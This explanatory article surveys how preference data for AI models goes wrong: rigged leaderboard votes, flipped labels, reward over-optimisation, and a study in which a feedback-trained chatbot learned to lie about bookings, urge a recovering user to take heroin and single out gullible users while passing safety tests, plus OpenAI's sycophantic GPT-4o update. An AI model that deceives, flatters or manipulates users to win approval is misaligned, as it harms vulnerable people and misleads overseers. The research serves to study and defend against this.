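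Attackers can raise a target model's rank by voting in comparisons that don't include it. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), they vote for the target whenever it appears and otherwise vote for the worse of the two answers. Bradley–Terry scores depend on the whole network of comparisons, so a loss for one of the target's rivals can lift the target's rank.

Changing very few votes can change which model ranks first if those votes are the most influential ones. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing 0.003 per cent of votes could change the top of the ranking. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimated how much each of 57,477 Arena votes contributed to the top model's lead. Reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough to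 put another model first. Even 30 random changes barely affected the ranking.

These results reflect how close the top models were as much as the danger of fraud. If three votes separate two models, we can't tell from the data which is better. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the overtaking model to be ahead by more than the margin of error, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. A real attacker also can't reverse other people's votes or choose which models the site will pair.

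### What leaderboard operators changed

Arena already limited votes and screened for bots, and its developers worked with the researchers behind the thousand-vote attack to add defences. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 it tightened its filters for repeated prompts, which remove about 10 per cent of votes, and for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity, which account for less than 4 per cent. In September it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, to exclude people who vote arbitrarily, but it hasn't said how many such users it finds.

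In January 2026, Arena applied its filters more consistently and saw only minimal changes in rank. One would expect this result if most bad votes are random and cancel out, or if the filters miss most of them.

Arena has also corrected for habits that voters share. When it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. It now estimates both biases along with the models' scores. Arena can do this because it knows which answer was on the left, but it can't correct for a shortcut that it hasn't thought to measure.

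Arena now also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst position that the margins of error allow for each model, so readers can see when two models are effectively tied. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) proposes calculating how many rigged votes a claim about two models could withstand, and tests the method on 1.8 million Arena votes.

Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard for AI agents has used votes and other proxies, such as file downloads and retries. One proxy measured how quickly an agent recovered from errors, so it gave no credit to agents that made none. Arena replaced that measure in October.

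None of these changes stops a developer from appealing to sincere voters. In 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made this clearer. Developers may also test several unreleased versions. If ten versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by five points, the highest score will be about eight points too high on average. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that such scores remain preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release, which should reduce this advantage.

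### Wrong labels in preference data

Preference data used in training shapes how a model behaves, whereas a leaderboard only ranks finished models. To measure the effect of bad labels, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public dataset of human comparisons after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of them. Someone who guesses is wrong half the time, so swapping 10 per cent of labels has roughly the effect of 20 per cent of raters guessing.

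At that level, the reward model picked the right answer only 0.9 percentage points less often. But the average gap between the scores it gave to better and worse answers shrank much faster. For a small model, the gap halved when Wu swapped 16 per cent of the labels, and for a larger one, it halved at 33 per cent. In simple theory, the gap for nearly even pairs halves at 25 per cent, which is between the two results. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so the smaller gaps hardly affected it.

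*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ratings on a scale. Its reward model's accuracy on a standard test was 84 per cent with clean labels, 80 per cent when a quarter of the labels were random, 76 per cent when half were random, and 53 per cent, close to guessing, when all were random. As the random share rose from a quarter to a half, accuracy fell by less than a point on safety questions, but by about four points in one of the two hardest categories and about ten in the other.

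Systematic errors can do less harm than random ones, or much more. When the same experiment shifted ratings up or down the scale, accuracy stayed between 81 and 85 per cent, because a rater who is always two points too generous still puts the better answer first. Errors that depend on the content of the answers are more dangerous. Wu also swapped 30 per cent of labels among either the pairs with the clearest winner or the closest pairs. Swapping the clear pairs did little damage to the reward model, but swapping the close ones nearly destroyed what it had learned.

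The simple averages don't predict that result. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. The test was harsher than real carelessness because it gave every close pair the wrong label, while someone who guessed on close pairs would still get half of them right.

Random errors can also lead to a systematic bias. With half of the labels swapped, the data contained no information about which answers people preferred, yet the correlation between an answer's length and its reward model score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39. A company whose raters guessed could therefore end up with a chatbot that rambles, even if none of the raters liked long answers.

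Asking raters to explain their choices may not catch wrong labels, because a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the recorded choice is right. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between AI answers and then justify each choice. On 200 occasions, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the time, and their justifications were no shorter or quicker than usual.

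### Training methods that tolerate bad labels

Many developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares DPO with versions designed to withstand wrong labels, including Dr.DPO. The table shows how often one of the trained models beat the same model before preference training, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

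| Task and method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Conversation, Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Summaries, Dr.DPO | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |

Flipping 40 per cent of labels has the same effect as 80 per cent of raters guessing. At that level, ordinary DPO lost most of its benefit on summaries, while Dr.DPO lost little. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that every method it tested got worse as flips rose to 30 per cent, but the robust ones declined more slowly.

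*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to comparisons that look unreliable. In tests scored by an AI judge, its model, trained with 30 per cent of labels flipped, won 55 per cent of the time against a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A model trained by ordinary DPO on the flipped labels won 34.5 per cent of the time against the same opponent.

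The method did this while finding only about 30 per cent of the flips. It also marked down 11 to 13 per cent of the labels that the researchers hadn't changed. Out of 100 comparisons with 30 flips, it would catch about nine flips and mark down about eight other labels, though some of those eight may have been mistakes by the original raters. Finding bad labels can't explain all of the method's success, and part of it may come from relying less on any single comparison.

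Nobody knows how many labels in real datasets are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels are wrong in the dataset of human comparisons that Wu used. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25 per cent of labels that a model disagreed with, and training on the result produced a better chatbot. Some of those labels may have recorded a minority's real preference, which reversing them would erase.

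Most of these experiments also flip labels at random, although real errors probably depend on the question. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models flips that depend on the content of the two answers. Even then, a method can only identify errors by how badly they fit the rest of the data, so it has the same weakness as the Dawid–Skene method when most raters take the same shortcut.

### When training against a reward model makes answers worse

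Even with clean labels, optimising hard enough against a reward model lowers true quality. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton first measured this over-optimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

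One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the drift from the original model in nats, the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how soon the errors catch up. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Quality peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers, with a gain of 1. Choosing from 22,000 answers takes d to 3, and the gain falls to 0.75, although the proxy's score is higher than ever. Reinforcement learning produces a similar rise and fall, with the formula R = d(α − β ln d).

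More preference data raised the peak and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

The labels in this experiment contained no random errors, so over-optimisation can happen without careless raters. Carelessness alone may not cause it, because bell-curve noise makes high scores overstate quality without making the top-scoring answers worse. For quality to fall, the proxy must be wrong in a way that optimisation can exploit, such as by overrating long answers.

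Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable result depends on the amount of data. In their model, the gain in true quality can be at most about

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the allowed drift in nats, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Developers should therefore let the model drift further only as the logarithm of the data grows. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the data by 22 per cent.

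Shared bias is therefore a bigger worry than a shortage of data for anyone with many comparisons. By the same formula, discarding half of 300,000 comparisons lowers the ceiling by about 3 per cent, so a filter that removes many honest raters may still be worth using if it also removes a shared bias. Such a filter would not suit a company with 3,000 comparisons, because losing half would take it below the threshold that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found.

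Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well, even when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. The noise fell mostly on close pairs, which Wu found to be the most sensitive, but it made the labels on those pairs more random instead of reversing them all. The result concerns the shape of the curve, which can stay the same even if noise lowers every score. An AI model also supplied the labels in this study.

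*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes research in which true quality could also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds that over-optimisation persists across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows it, but each round helps less. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) links larger AI judges to higher true quality, based on only 16 combinations of model sizes and settings.

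Developers can't use the proxy's own scores to decide when to stop optimizing against it. Wu used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers and judged the choices with the undamaged one. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones. The damaged model's scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is higher than the highest of two even if the scores are unrelated to quality.

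### A model that learns whom to manipulate

Feedback can also go wrong when users answer sincerely and the model learns to exploit them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, another AI model rated them, and the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst.

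One experiment trained a chatbot on ratings in four situations: emotional support, booking tickets, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned to do whatever earned good ratings. When the booking system failed, the chatbot told users it had made their reservation. It also encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a critic's visit.

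These users all rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for emotional support because many people value honest advice. The researchers therefore repeated that experiment with only 2 per cent of users susceptible. The chatbot still learned to give those users harmful answers while treating the other 98 per cent appropriately. In one comparison, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The chatbot praised the independent user for recognising the problem but told the gullible one that his staff and family were to blame.

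The simulation made targeting easier than it might be in practice, because the chatbot had notes describing each user's character. In further tests where half of the users were susceptible, it could also learn to identify those users from subtler cues, though sometimes less reliably. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because a chatbot usually has no information about them.

The safeguards worked poorly:

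- Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve scores on safety tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.
- Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some situations. But when this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.
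- Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, scores were no different from those before training.

Random spot checks would also be unreliable. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations would see an average of two with a susceptible user, and would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none.

### How careless ratings hide manipulation

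Careless users and manipulated users can leave the same feedback record. If a chatbot has manipulated 2 per cent of users into approving harmful answers, and another 5 per cent click thumbs-up on everything, an analyst who looks for users who like every answer will find mostly careless ones. The analyst might then dismiss the manipulated users as careless too. Excluding the whole group from training would remove the reward for manipulating susceptible users, but excluding it only from the statistics would hide the harm while training still rewarded the manipulation.

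Careless ratings can also hide careful users' complaints. Suppose careful users approve of 70 per cent of the old chatbot's answers and 66 per cent of a new, more flattering one's. If half of all users clicked at random, this four-point difference would halve, but the developer could still detect it with more ratings. If that half instead read only the friendly opening line and approved of the new version four points more often, the difference would disappear no matter how many ratings the developer collected. Williams and colleagues didn't simulate careless users, so the size of this effect in a real product is unknown.

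### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company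 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI published no figures and called its assessment early, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It attributes the problem to many people sincerely liking answers that were bad for them, not to careless users. Attention checks and minimum response times would not have detected this.

Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns. The trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also among the trial's measures, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well.

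OpenAI has since promised to add tests for flattery and to give more weight to the judgment of people who spend time talking to a new model. It also committed to blocking a release based on their concerns, even when user trials look good.
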